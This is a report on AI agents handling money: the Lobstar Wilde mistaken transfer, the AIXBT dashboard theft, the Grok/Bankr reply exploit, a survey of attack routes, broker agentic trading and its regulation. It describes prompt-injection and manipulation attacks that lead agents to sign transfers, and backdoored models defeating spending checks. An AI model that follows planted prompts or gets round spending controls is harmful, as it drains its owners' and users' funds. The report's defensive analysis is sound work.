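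A similar suit, *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), accuses the founders of Zerebro of promoting AI technology that didn't exist and secretly controlling the token's supply. ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death* reports that the claims include fraud and false advertising. The plaintiff still has to prove these allegations.

In suits like these, a court can order a company to produce its server logs, messages and signing records. Those records might show whether a person or a model chose each trade, which blockchain data do not show. The ai16z suit settled within four months of the complaint, without resolving that question.

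## Agents that lost their funds through error or deception

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent its entire holding of a memecoin, which it said was worth about $250,000. Outsiders got two other agents, AIXBT in 2025 and Grok in 2026, to send them money. Different causes call for different remedies. For example, teaching a model to read its balance correctly would not stop someone from using a stolen password.

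### How Lobstar Wilde sent everything

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent with OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he announced on 20 February that he had given it a wallet with 50,000 dollars of SOL, Solana's currency, and told it to make no mistakes. Its goal was to make a million dollars, and it could trade and transfer tokens without approval. It also had its own account on X. Pash wrote that he focused less on guardrails than on giving the agent desires and autonomy.

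Strangers soon created a token, LOBSTAR, named after the agent. They gave the agent's wallet 5 percent of the supply and a share of the trading fees. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money on X, usually with a mocking reply.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, describes what happened next:

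1. The agent's session crashed. Its transcript contained a tool call with a name of over 200 characters, so the model's provider rejected every further request.
2. Pash started a new session. The agent's files survived, but the model no longer had the old conversation in front of it.
3. He told the agent to read its old conversations. It resumed its tipping, but did not pick up that the wallet already held about 52 million LOBSTAR.
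4. A user asked for 4 SOL, about 320 dollars, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about 300 dollars of LOBSTAR.
5. It checked its balance only after the purchase, treated the whole balance as the new tokens and sent them all.

HodlFM reports that the blockchain shows 52.4 million tokens leaving the wallet at 16:32 UTC on 22 February. Pash found out when people on X began tagging him.

At the market price HodlFM used, 300 dollars would have bought roughly 36,000 tokens. The agent could have found this number by subtracting its balance before the purchase from its balance afterwards. Checking the price would also have caught the error, since 52.4 million tokens is nearly 1,500 times what 300 dollars would have bought.

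When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save anything important to a file, then summarises the conversation. The crash prevented both steps, because they require a working call to the model. But a saved balance would soon have been out of date, so looking up the balance before and after each purchase would be safer. Agents can also retain information they should have dropped, as when one of DXRG's agents kept following a strategy that its user had deleted.

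An X user called Branch suggested instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reported this as fact. However, the agent sent its whole balance, which a slip of three decimal places would cause only if the intended tip happened to be a thousandth of that balance. Pash's explanation is more likely because it doesn't depend on this coincidence.

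### What the tokens were worth

Estimates of the loss range from $250,000 to about $450,000. The agent's post, which ForkLog reproduces, gave the lower figure, as did Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*. HodlFM gives $441,788 and Pash about $450,000. Each figure is a nominal value, the number of tokens multiplied by a market price that was changing quickly.

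The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around 40,000 dollars, or 9 to 16 percent of the nominal value. Small tokens often trade against a pool that holds the token and a more established currency. If the pool holds 50,000 dollars of SOL, sellers can't take out more than that, however many tokens they sell, and each sale lowers the price of the next. LOBSTAR's total market value fell to about 600,000 dollars after the transfer, which made 5 percent of the supply worth 30,000 dollars. It then recovered to over 8 million.

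Pash had paid almost nothing for these tokens, so he mainly lost a chance to sell them. By the end of the weekend, trading fees and renewed interest in the token had brought the wallet to over 300,000 dollars. People who sold LOBSTAR during the crash took more ordinary losses, which nobody seems to have added up. If Pash had lost 50,000 dollars of his own, he could not have claimed it back from anyone. Customers of brokers that allow AI trading are in a similar position, since Finder reviewed five platforms and found that the terms of all five leave customers with the risk of an agent's trading decisions.

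Some X users suspected a publicity stunt, but HodlFM found no public confirmation. As with ai16z's trades, the blockchain can't settle the matter. The evidence for the crash comes from Pash, whose wallet gained from the attention. But his account is somewhat more credible because it includes details that make him look careless, such as running an outdated version of OpenClaw.

### AIXBT and its dashboard

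AIXBT is an agent on Virtuals Protocol that posts commentary on crypto markets. On 18 March 2025, it sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, to an attacker. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker allegedly got into the dashboard its operators use to control it at 2:00 UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts. The ether came from a "simulation wallet" that was meant for building model portfolios but held real money.

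The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) gives two explanations of the theft that are hard to reconcile. The agent's maintainer, who goes by 0rxbt, called it a "dashboard access hack" and said that nobody had manipulated the agent. But the article also suggests that the attacker used a series of social media posts to get the agent to send the funds.

If 0rxbt is right, the attacker had the same control as the operators and didn't need to deceive the model. This seems more likely, because it fits the report of prompts queued in the dashboard. However, that report may rest on 0rxbt's own statement, and 0rxbt had a reason to prefer this version, since a compromised dashboard is less damaging to admit than a defective agent that gives money to anyone with a clever prompt.

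The operators paused the dashboard, changed servers and replaced the wallet's keys. They had discovered the theft by the time The Block reported it, about 16 hours after the alleged break-in. There is no sign that they recovered the ether. The AIXBT token was down over 21 percent that day, so some of the loss probably fell on token holders who had no claim to the wallet. The wallet lacked a limit that someone in control of the dashboard couldn't bypass, such as a list of approved recipients stored elsewhere.

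### Grok, Bankr and a public reply

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on X. The service Bankr carries out crypto transactions that X users request in posts. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account had acquired a wallet this way, although nobody at xAI administered it, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

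In early May 2026, an attacker got Grok to publish a reply that Bankr's software treated as an order to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens. BeInCrypto reports that the tokens were worth nearly $174,000 at the time, but its headline figure is roughly $150,000. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* puts their value at about $200,000.

In this case, the attacker did deceive a model, Grok, but Grok only produced text. The money moved because Bankr treated a post from Grok's account as an instruction from the wallet's owner. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack. The developers accidentally left out that safeguard when they rewrote the agent, and added a stricter one after the theft. Routinely testing old safeguards after each rewrite would probably have caught the omission.

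The transfer also depended on a membership token in Grok's wallet, which unlocked wider transfer rights. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the token as a gift, while The Insider reports that it was already there. If BeInCrypto is right, a stranger could expand an agent's permissions by sending it a token. Gifts from strangers also raised the nominal value at risk in Lobstar Wilde's wallet to several times the 50,000 dollars that Pash had put in, so owners can't limit their exposure just by depositing a small sum.

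The attacker quickly sold the tokens and deleted his X profile within minutes of the transfer. It is unclear how long Bankr took to notice. Bankr says that 80 percent of the funds were returned, but the DRB Task Force, a group that disputes Bankr's account, says the attacker offered to return them only after the token's community had obtained his personal details. The other 20 percent, or $30,000 to $40,000, remained in dispute. The Insider reports that the attacker might keep it as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

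Bankr has since added settings that let users disable actions triggered by replies on X, restrict the permissions of API keys and limit which internet addresses may connect. These settings are optional, so they won't protect a wallet like Grok's, which nobody administered.

### Classifying the failures

Mao and colleagues sort threats to financial agents into five groups: the integrity of the agent's decisions, the authorisation of its transactions, trust between agents, market manipulation, and compliance with financial rules. They also describe 12 routes by which a failure in one part of a system can harm another. They found these routes by taking pairs of components, such as a tool and a wallet, and checking whether a compromise of the first could harm the second while bypassing the second's defences.

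| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Malicious text leads the agent to sign a transaction |
| Tool to reasoning | A tool returns false data, and the agent acts on it |
| Tool to transaction | A tool alters a transaction after the agent has decided on it |
| Supply chain to integrity | A plugin with a backdoor silently alters transactions |
| Prompt to key | Malicious text gets past the protection around the signing key |
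| Model to authorisation | A backdoor in the model defeats the check on spending |
| Agent to market | Another party exploits the model's biases in a negotiation |
| Collusion to escrow | Dishonest evaluators release money held for a deal |
| Oracle to position | Small distortions in a data feed gradually shift a portfolio |
| Identity to market | Fake identities build up trust and then manipulate a market |
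| Negotiation to compliance | Agents split payments to stay below reporting thresholds |
| Regulation to integrity | Someone exploits gaps in the rules to launder money |

The survey describes the first four as the most immediate risks, and the routes from model to authorisation and from regulation to integrity as more speculative.

The Grok theft was a clear case of a prompt leading to a transaction. It also involved trust between agents, because Bankr took Grok's output as input. Mao and colleagues recommend tagging messages between agents with their origin, and Bankr's block on replies from Grok was a crude version of this.

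AIXBT is harder to classify because the attacker's instructions were text but, according to the maintainer, came through the operators' own control panel. The system had no obvious way to distinguish these prompts from legitimate ones, so filters for malicious text would have helped little. Stronger login security would probably have helped more.

Lobstar Wilde fits none of the 12 routes, because no one attacked it. Chloe (2026), a writer for the crypto site ChainCatcher, lists social engineering among the weaknesses the incident exposed. But the tetanus story explains at most why the agent sent a tip, not the amount, and the agent had already been tipping beggars for days.

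The survey covers this kind of error under transaction authorisation, as a mismatch between what an agent intends and what it submits. One remedy is for the agent to declare its intention first, so that separate software can check the transaction against it. This would have caught the error if Lobstar Wilde had declared a tip of 300 dollars, but not if it had declared a tip of 52.4 million tokens, because the declaration would have matched the transaction.

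### Defences outside the model

Mao and colleagues say the most robust single defence is software that checks each transaction against fixed rules, though the delay it adds can be costly in fast markets.

| Control | What it limits | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per transfer | The damage from one mistake | Almost none below the cap; larger transfers need approval |
| Daily cap | The total from many small transfers | Almost none until the agent reaches the cap, then up to a day |
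| Approved recipients | Payments to strangers | Almost none for known recipients; new ones need approval |
| Delay | Transfers that someone notices and cancels in time | The whole delay, on every transfer it covers |
| Second signature | Transfers that a separate signer would reject | Under a second for simple software; minutes or hours for a person |

A list of approved recipients could have stopped all three transfers if the attacker couldn't edit it. But it would also have stopped Lobstar Wilde from tipping strangers. Such a list doesn't restrict trades, so an agent could still lose its money by buying a worthless token.

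Delaying a transfer helps only if someone notices it before it goes through. Pash learned of the transfer from people who had seen it on X, when it was already final. An hour's delay would have helped him only if the software had also sent him an alert. AIXBT's operators might have missed an alert at 2:00 UTC, depending on where they lived.

Delays are more practical for withdrawals than for trades. The survey discusses an auction that protects traders from price manipulation but takes 300 to 800 milliseconds, which is too slow for arbitrage that depends on speed. An agent that rebalances a portfolio once a week could easily wait an hour.

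A second signature protects funds only if the signer approves the same transaction that is sent. Halborn (2026), a blockchain security company, reports that Superfortune AI lost about $15.18 million in tokens in May 2026. The tokens were supposed to go to a contract for distribution, but an attacker's address replaced the contract's address during a multi-signature transaction. Despite the project's name, there is no evidence that an AI agent controlled the wallet.

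### Lobstar Wilde with two caps

Suppose Pash had set a cap of 500 dollars per transfer, which is more than the agent's usual tips. The software would have refused the transfer of 52.4 million tokens, but the agent could have tried again with smaller amounts. At HodlFM's valuation, it could have emptied its LOBSTAR holding in

441,788 ÷ 500 ≈ 884 transfers.

At one transfer a minute, this would take less than 15 hours. A cap per transfer therefore limits the damage from a single mistake, but the agent could still lose everything it holds.

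Now suppose he had set a cap of 2,000 dollars in any 24 hours instead. This would still have allowed six tips of 300 dollars a day. The agent could have lost 2,000 dollars in one transfer, but it would have needed at least 220 days to lose everything. The table shows the largest possible losses if the price stays constant and the agent makes at most one transfer a minute:

| Limit | One transfer | Six hours | 24 hours |
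|---|---|---|---|
| None | $441,788 | $441,788 | $441,788 |
| $500 per transfer | $500 | $180,000 | $441,788 |
| $2,000 per 24 hours | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Both | $500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Lobstar Wilde's session had been down for over six hours when Pash checked on it, so six hours is a realistic time for an owner to be away. The daily cap should cover any 24-hour period rather than reset at midnight, because otherwise the agent could spend 2,000 dollars just before midnight and another 2,000 just after.

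Both caps depend on a correct valuation of the tokens. The agent treated 52.4 million LOBSTAR as a purchase of about 300 dollars, so if the software had relied on the agent's valuation, neither cap would have blocked the transfer. The software needs to get the price from an independent source and refuse any transfer it cannot value. The caps also need to cover tokens that the owner never deposited. If Pash had capped only SOL transfers, the agent could still have given away all its LOBSTAR.

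## Retail brokers that let AI agents trade for customers

Robinhood, a US broker with roughly 29 million customers, opened its platform to AI agents on 27 May 2026. As a regulated company, Robinhood handles the agents' orders and can refuse them, whereas no intermediary could stop Lobstar Wilde's mistake from reaching the blockchain. If Robinhood accepts a bad order, its terms make the customer responsible for the loss.

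### How Agentic Trading works

To connect an agent, the customer adds the address of Robinhood's MCP server to an AI application such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, then logs in to Robinhood and opens a separate "Agentic" account, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The agent can place trades only in that account, so it can't spend more than the customer has put there. At launch, agents could trade only shares. Options followed shortly afterwards, and Robinhood confirmed on 1 July that crypto would be next, according to a July guide from Finder.

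The agent can trade only in the separate account, but it can see the account numbers, positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Someone who gives an agent 500 dollars and keeps 80,000 in another account risks only the 500 on its trades, but the AI provider may receive the details of both accounts. Robinhood (2026) warns in its launch announcement that such data leaves its security environment and falls under the provider's terms.

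Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the available tools, including ones that fetch prices and simulate, place and cancel orders. The simulation returns warnings about the order to the model, so the customer may never see them. Robinhood says that agents will preview orders "when appropriate" and that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

Robinhood sends the customer a phone notification each time the agent trades, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. A market order for a popular share usually fills within seconds, so the notification comes too late to stop that trade, though the customer may still be able to disconnect the agent before the next one.

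This matters for instructions that repeat. In one of Robinhood's examples, the customer tells the agent to buy 100 dollars of a share every time its price falls 2 percent or more in a day. Suppose a program wakes the agent every two minutes during the 6.5-hour trading day, and the share opens 3 percent down and stays there. If the agent keeps no record of its first purchase, the condition will be met at all 195 checks and the agent could spend 19,500 dollars. A limit of 200 dollars per trade would not prevent this, because each purchase is only 100 dollars. The agent would stop when the separate account ran out of money, or when the customer noticed the second purchase and disconnected it.

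Disconnecting an agent probably doesn't cancel its waiting orders. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees who tested a later product, switching off the agent does not cancel or reverse any order Robinhood has already received. The customer would have to cancel any waiting orders separately and sell any unwanted shares at the current price.

### How many customers use it

Robinhood (2026) reports that by late September over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and their agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Those customers are about 0.5 percent of its total. Most of these uses are probably not trades, because the tools also fetch prices and balances, although *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes the agents as "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. Each account averages about 200 uses a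 day, which an agent would reach by checking one price every two minutes while the market is open.

Neither figure shows how much money the agents manage, how often they trade or how many customers have lost money. Some customers may have opened an account and never funded it. Most agents in DXRG's two fleets lost money, but they traded memecoins and leveraged contracts, so their results are a poor guide to how an agent would do if it rebalanced a portfolio of large-company shares every few months.

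We also don't know how often customers dispute their agents' trades. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did, but it doesn't explain how this works for outside agents. Those conversations take place in another company's application, and an MCP server normally receives only the tool calls. If a customer typed "sell half my Ford shares" and the agent sold all of them, Robinhood's records might show only a valid order to sell.

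### Robinhood's own agents

In September, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, for customers who don't want to set up a connection. In the demonstration Roberts saw, the customer could choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent still gets a separate account. By default, the customer has to approve each trade, but can switch this off.

This default improves on the May version, in which customers largely relied on an outside application to ask for their approval. But it conflicts with Loops, a feature Robinhood plans to add, which will repeat an instruction on a schedule or around the clock, for example to look for opportunities while the customer sleeps. An agent that finds one overnight has to wait for approval unless the customer has turned approvals off, so customers who want to use Loops at night have a strong reason to remove the main safeguard.

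Under the employee agreement, automated tasks could run as often as every minute and place several trades each time. Testers had to accept that they might not see quotes, disclosures and other information that Robinhood would normally show before a trade, even when the law requires Robinhood to show it. They also took responsibility for any manipulative trading by the agent, whether or not they intended it. An agent that keeps placing and cancelling large orders could look like a trader trying to mislead the market, which is illegal, and a customer who only asked it to "get the best price" may not know that. Robinhood may have given its customers different terms.

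According to the agreement, Robinhood also logs testers' prompts, the agent's output and its actions. If it does the same for customers, it should have much better evidence of who chose a trade than anyone has for the crypto funds, where outsiders could see only wallet transactions.

### What the other brokers allow

Robinhood was not the first. Public, another US broker, began rolling out its Agents on 31 March. Coinbase for Agents, which trades crypto, followed on 11 June, and the financial company SoFi launched Composer in late June. Webull, also a broker, offers an MCP server. Finder compared their disclosures in August:

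| Product | What the customer approves | Limits | Terms on mistaken trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | Whatever the customer has told the agent to ask about | The money in a separate account | Customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders |
| Public Agents | Each agent, before it goes live | Agents act only inside the customer's Public account | Customer alone must judge the strategy and check the instructions |
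| SoFi Composer | Trading rules, set in advance | The rules themselves | Customer makes the final decision on every trade |
| Coinbase for Agents | Permissions | A separate sub-account, with caps on capital and trade size and a choice of assets | Customer takes full responsibility for trading |
| Webull MCP Server | Order details, which the customer must verify | No separate account in Webull's disclosures | Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions |

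The companies use "approval" to mean different things. A customer of Public who approves an agent accepts all the trades it will later make, including those in market conditions the customer never considered. A Robinhood customer who has trade approvals turned on sees each order, which gives more control but takes more attention. Anthropic's testers paid less attention to approval requests as they saw more of them, and a customer who has approved 40 sensible trades may not read the next one closely.

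Composer seems closer to a traditional trading bot than to an agent, because the customer sets the rules in advance, though AI can help write the strategy. The customer can also test the rules on past prices, which makes mistakes easier to find before they lose the customer money. A rule that worked on past prices can still fail.

The Webull arrangement looks the riskiest for an inattentive customer because the agent connects to the main brokerage account, so a mistake could affect all the customer's savings there. Coinbase fairly compares its product, a capped sub-account, to a gift card, but a customer can still lose everything in the sub-account.

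Coinbase also sells Coinbase Advisor, a separate product for which it accepts more legal responsibility. Coinbase Advisor is registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as an investment adviser, owes customers a fiduciary duty (a duty to put their interests first) and needs their approval before it acts. Its terms still make customers responsible for their own trading.

### Why SIPC does not cover a bad trade

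When a US broker fails and customers' assets are missing, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to 500,000 dollars per customer, of which no more than 250,000 can be for cash. It does not cover a fall in the value of an investment or claims about bad advice.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy $500 of a stock, and the agent mistakenly buys $5,000 worth. The price then falls by 40 percent, leaving shares worth $3,000. Nothing is missing from the account, because it holds every share the agent bought. If the broker went bankrupt the next day, SIPC would try to restore those shares to the customer, but it would not cover the $2,000 loss.

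The customer could complain to the broker that nobody authorised the larger purchase. But Robinhood's terms say that customers authorise the agent to trade when they open the account, and that Robinhood isn't responsible for losses from the agent's decisions. Robinhood's employee agreement sends disputes to arbitration under its general customer agreement. A claim against the AI developer may be no easier, because the broker's terms don't determine what the developer owes.

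### Whether the agent is the customer's tool

Robinhood treats an outside agent as a third-party tool that the customer chose. According to Roberts, Robinhood takes a similar view of the agents it hosts and compares their suggestions to ones a customer might get from the internet or a friend.

This comparison matters because Regulation Best Interest requires a US broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. The rule doesn't apply when the broker only carries out the customer's own orders. If the agent's choices count as the customer's own, Robinhood doesn't have to check whether it was sensible to put all of a retired customer's savings in one technology stock.

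The argument that brokers aren't responsible for an agent's trades is fairly strong when the customer built the agent. The customer picked the model, wrote the strategy and could have placed the same orders by hand. Brokers aren't responsible for trades a customer bases on a spreadsheet, and it would be odd to make them responsible for all software that can connect to an account.

Robinhood has a weaker case for disclaiming responsibility for its own agents. It selects the models, provides the tools and market data, and sells extra data subscriptions. In its employee agreement, Robinhood calls the agent "a first-party experience" that runs on a third-party model, but says it does not author or endorse the output. DXRG's agents favoured the contracts on the list displayed to them, so a broker that designs the display may influence trades without explicitly recommending any. Yet *Put institutional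 power to work*, the page that advertises Robinhood's own agents, still carries the disclosure that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the third-party agents that customers connect. Customers could easily think this disclosure also covers Robinhood's own agents.

On 23 June, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, with 13 questions about agentic trading. A press release from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), also lists Brittany Pettersen as a signatory, but her name is not on the letter. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, ask whether a customer's use of an outside agent removes any of a broker's duties. They list Regulation Best Interest, supervision, record-keeping, cybersecurity and best execution (the duty to seek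 the most favourable terms for an order).

Best execution and record-keeping duties apply even to orders that customers choose themselves, so they should still apply when software chooses the order. Even if Robinhood is right that an agent is only a tool, that is an argument against the duties that come with a recommendation, not against these two.

The lawmakers also ask when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. US law broadly defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of giving paid advice about securities. An AI company seems to do something similar when it charges for an agent that reads a customer's portfolio and picks shares to suit it. The company could argue that it sells a general-purpose model, which can also write a letter or book a flight, and that it may not know that a particular customer uses it to trade. A company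 that sells a specialised trading agent would find this harder to argue.

Registration would give customers someone to hold responsible, but it could lead developers to stop their agents from trading at all. Customers might then use models that nobody supervises, or give an agent their password to use on the broker's website. A narrower rule could apply only to companies that advertise an agent for investing or supply it through a broker.

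### What the SEC and FINRA have said

Atkins had already said in May that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). But when a customer connects a developer's model to a broker's account, it isn't obvious who has deployed it. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) makes this point about the House letter. Atkins's principle applies much more clearly to Robinhood's own agents, since Robinhood offers them in its own app.

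The lawmakers asked for a reply by 31 July. By 13 August, the personal blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply, and Finder also reported none that month. The SEC may have answered privately. It had little obligation to answer, because the letter was a request from members of the minority party rather than a subpoena. According to the blog, the SEC's July regulatory agenda contained no plan for a rule on agentic trading.

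The letter urges the SEC to revisit a proposal it made in 2023 and withdrew in 2025 on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive technology. The proposal dealt with software that steers customers towards trades that profit the broker. It could matter for agents that a broker supplies, but it would do little to stop an unbiased agent from misreading an instruction.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, has said more about agents. FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its oversight report for 2026, and Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that this was the first of these reports to discuss the risks of agents. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (January 2026) states that FINRA is creating no new requirements and that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in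 GenAI* describes "trade execution agents", which analyse markets, generate strategies and carry out transactions with varying levels of human oversight. It also invites firms to discuss their plans.

FINRA is concerned that agents may act without approval, go beyond what the user intended, reveal sensitive data or make decisions that are hard to trace, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. FINRA also warns about badly designed reward functions, the measures of success that a developer trains an agent to maximise. For example, an agent trained to maximise one-month returns might learn to take large risks, because these often pay off within a month. FINRA recommends that brokers track agents' actions, build in safeguards and decide when a person should be involved.

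Most of this is advice. DLA Piper (2025) quotes FINRA as saying that firms "may want to consider" steps such as supervisory processes and robust testing. FINRA's reminder about existing rules refers to firms that use AI in their own business, so it clearly applies to a broker whose staff use an agent to route orders, and probably to a broker that offers an agent in its app. It is much less clear what a broker must do about an outside agent that a customer has connected, which was the main product on the market for most of 2026.

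### When many agents make the same trade

Thousands of similar agents can cause trouble together even if a broker checks one customer's agent and finds nothing wrong. Two agents that run on the same model, receive the same news and have similar instructions may well reach the same decision without communicating. Something like this happened at DXRG, where nearly half of the active agents bought the same token within an hour, though users may have contributed.

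Suppose a tenth of Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts each hold $2,000 of the same company's shares, and their agents all decide to sell after a bad headline. Their orders would total $30 million. This would hardly affect a company whose shares trade for billions of dollars a day. But if a small company's shares normally trade for $5 million a day, the agents would be trying to sell six days' worth within minutes. The price would fall sharply, and other agents instructed to sell after a fall would then sell too.

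Differences between customers make this less likely. They give their agents different goals, choose between models, and respond at different times if they keep trade approvals on. Retail traders also herded before they had agents, as they did with GameStop shares in 2021.

Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said in April that the Bank's testing of AI risks would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In her June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden says the Bank hopes to learn from its simulated markets which aspects of an agent's design drive herding. She also asks whether authorities should be able to restrict or halt all trading if defective AI models cause a crash, and compares this to circuit breakers and kill switches, but she does not propose a specific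 rule.

US exchanges already have circuit breakers, which normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, the exchanges close for the day. The halts apply whatever caused the fall, so they would also interrupt a crash that AI agents started. A smaller fall wouldn't trigger them, and neither would a rush into a few shares that barely moved the index.

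A trading halt that applied only to agents could start earlier and let people keep trading. Brokers would first have to identify agents' orders. Robinhood can do this fairly easily because the orders come from dedicated accounts, but an agent that operates a broker's website through a browser looks much like a customer. Stopping agents could also make a fall in prices worse, because some of them might be buying while others sell. Customers whose agents had borrowed money or written options could be left with positions that need attention, and might be asleep.

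Breeden also asks whether developers could build public policy objectives into agents. A customer may reasonably object to an agent that holds a falling share to help keep the market stable. Measures that disadvantage each customer only slightly would be easier to justify, such as having agents spread large sales over several hours or start their scheduled checks at random times.

### What Knight Capital shows about pre-trade checks

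Years before AI agents existed, an automated trading error cost Knight Capital, a US company that handled orders for retail brokers, over 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 SEC order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and orders meant for the new software triggered old code on the eighth. That code split each customer order into smaller ones but could no longer detect when the customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

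The agent in the earlier example made the same mistake on a small scale. It bought a share 195 times because it had no record of its first purchase. Each order looked normal, but the total was wrong.

The SEC's Market Access Rule already prohibited this. It requires brokers with access to an exchange to check orders before sending them, and to control those checks themselves. The checks must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to any software that could stop the orders. It paid a $12 million penalty.

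Brokers that accept agents' orders have to make these checks too, whatever their terms say about third-party tools. A well-designed check should catch an order for 100,000 shares from an account that usually buys ten, or the same order sent 50 times in a minute. It may miss the 195 purchases, because they are two minutes apart and the account has enough money for them.

The rule also protects brokers and markets more than it protects customers from their own decisions. If an agent spends an account's entire balance on shares in a worthless company, the broker takes no credit risk and the order has a normal price and size, so it would pass the checks. The checks also can't detect that an agent bought shares in the wrong company, acted on a false news report or traded so often that costs used up the customer's money.

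They also don't work well against herding. In the example above, each customer sells 2,000 dollars of shares that they own. A single broker might notice 15,000 customers selling at once, but it couldn't easily tell a fault from a sensible response to bad news. If the customers were spread over five brokers, no broker would see the total.

Knight's staff also had trouble stopping the trades because they didn't know which software was at fault. One attempted repair made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. At a broker with many agents, a similar failure might come from a model update that changes how thousands of them interpret the same instruction. Customers can disconnect their own agents, but only the broker or the developer could stop all of them quickly. Brokers should therefore practise switching off one model or the whole MCP server, and decide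 beforehand what happens to pending orders.

### The case for access and the case against it

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, describes agents as tools "once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". An ordinary investor can now ask in plain English whether a portfolio depends too heavily on one industry, test a strategy on past prices and have software carry it out. This used to require programming skills or a paid professional. Atkins similarly argues that AI can give investors sophisticated tools they lacked, and even the House letter says agents may help people make faster and better-informed decisions.

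Without an agent, many customers would invest on their own rather than with a careful human adviser. They may sell in a panic, forget to rebalance for years or follow tips on social media, and an agent that sticks to a sensible plan could easily do better. People were already connecting agents to brokers through unofficial routes before May. An official connection with a separate account is safer than handing over a password, and banning official connections would probably push the most determined users back to the unofficial ones.

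Access to a model does not give customers the other advantages that institutions have. A hedge fund has lower trading costs, enough capital to survive a run of losses, risk managers who can overrule a trader, and staff who check the software. If 150,000 customers use the same few models and the same data, any opportunity the models find is likely to disappear before most customers can trade on it. Robinhood's claim that customers are "at a disadvantage" without its service is a sales pitch from a company that benefits when customers trade more.

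The costs also take a larger share of small accounts. Most of the data subscriptions that Robinhood has announced for its agents cost 10 dollars a month. At that price, one subscription takes 12 percent of a 1,000-dollar account in a year, which is more than most investors can expect to earn. An institution can spread the same cost over millions of dollars. Model use may cost extra once the free period for GPT-6 Luna ends, though Robinhood's executives told Roberts that the cost would be negligible for most transactions.

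Robinhood already has data that could do much to settle this disagreement. Customers need an ordinary investing account before they can open an agentic one, so Robinhood could compare each customer's returns in the two accounts, after all fees and subscriptions. The comparison would be imperfect because people may give agents only money they are willing to gamble with. Robinhood could partly correct for this by measuring how each customer's total returns changed after they started using an agent, then comparing that with the change for similar customers who never used one.

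## AI agents that make payments, and the banks that block them

An agent that trades through a broker mostly swaps one of the customer's assets for another, while an agent that makes payments sends the customer's money to someone else. On 2 March, the Spanish bank Santander (2026) and the card network Mastercard (2026) announced that they had completed Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The payment went through Santander's live systems, so real money probably moved. But Santander made the payment in "a controlled environment" and said it was not a commercial rollout.

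The agent bought a T-shirt in Spain, according to The Independent's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent* (2026). Santander did not disclose the item, the price or what the agent decided. It said that its system lets agents pay within preset limits and permissions, but did not give the limits for this purchase. The agent may have compared dozens of shirts, or it may only have filled in the checkout page for one that a person had picked. The purchase is best seen as a demonstration that a bank's ordinary systems can process an agent's payment, rather than as evidence that an agent can shop well.

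Two days later, Mastercard announced a similar first with the banks DBS and UOB in Singapore, where an agent booked a ride to the airport.

### A card payment, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy "a plain black T-shirt for under 20 euros" and lets it pay by card. The details vary between card networks, but such a payment generally works like this:

1. The user adds a card to the agent's application and sets limits. The bank that issued the card confirms that the request really comes from the cardholder, for example through its own app.
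2. The card network issues a payment token (unrelated to crypto tokens). This is a substitute for the card number that works only under set conditions, such as with one agent or up to a certain sum.
3. The agent chooses a shirt and submits the token at checkout.
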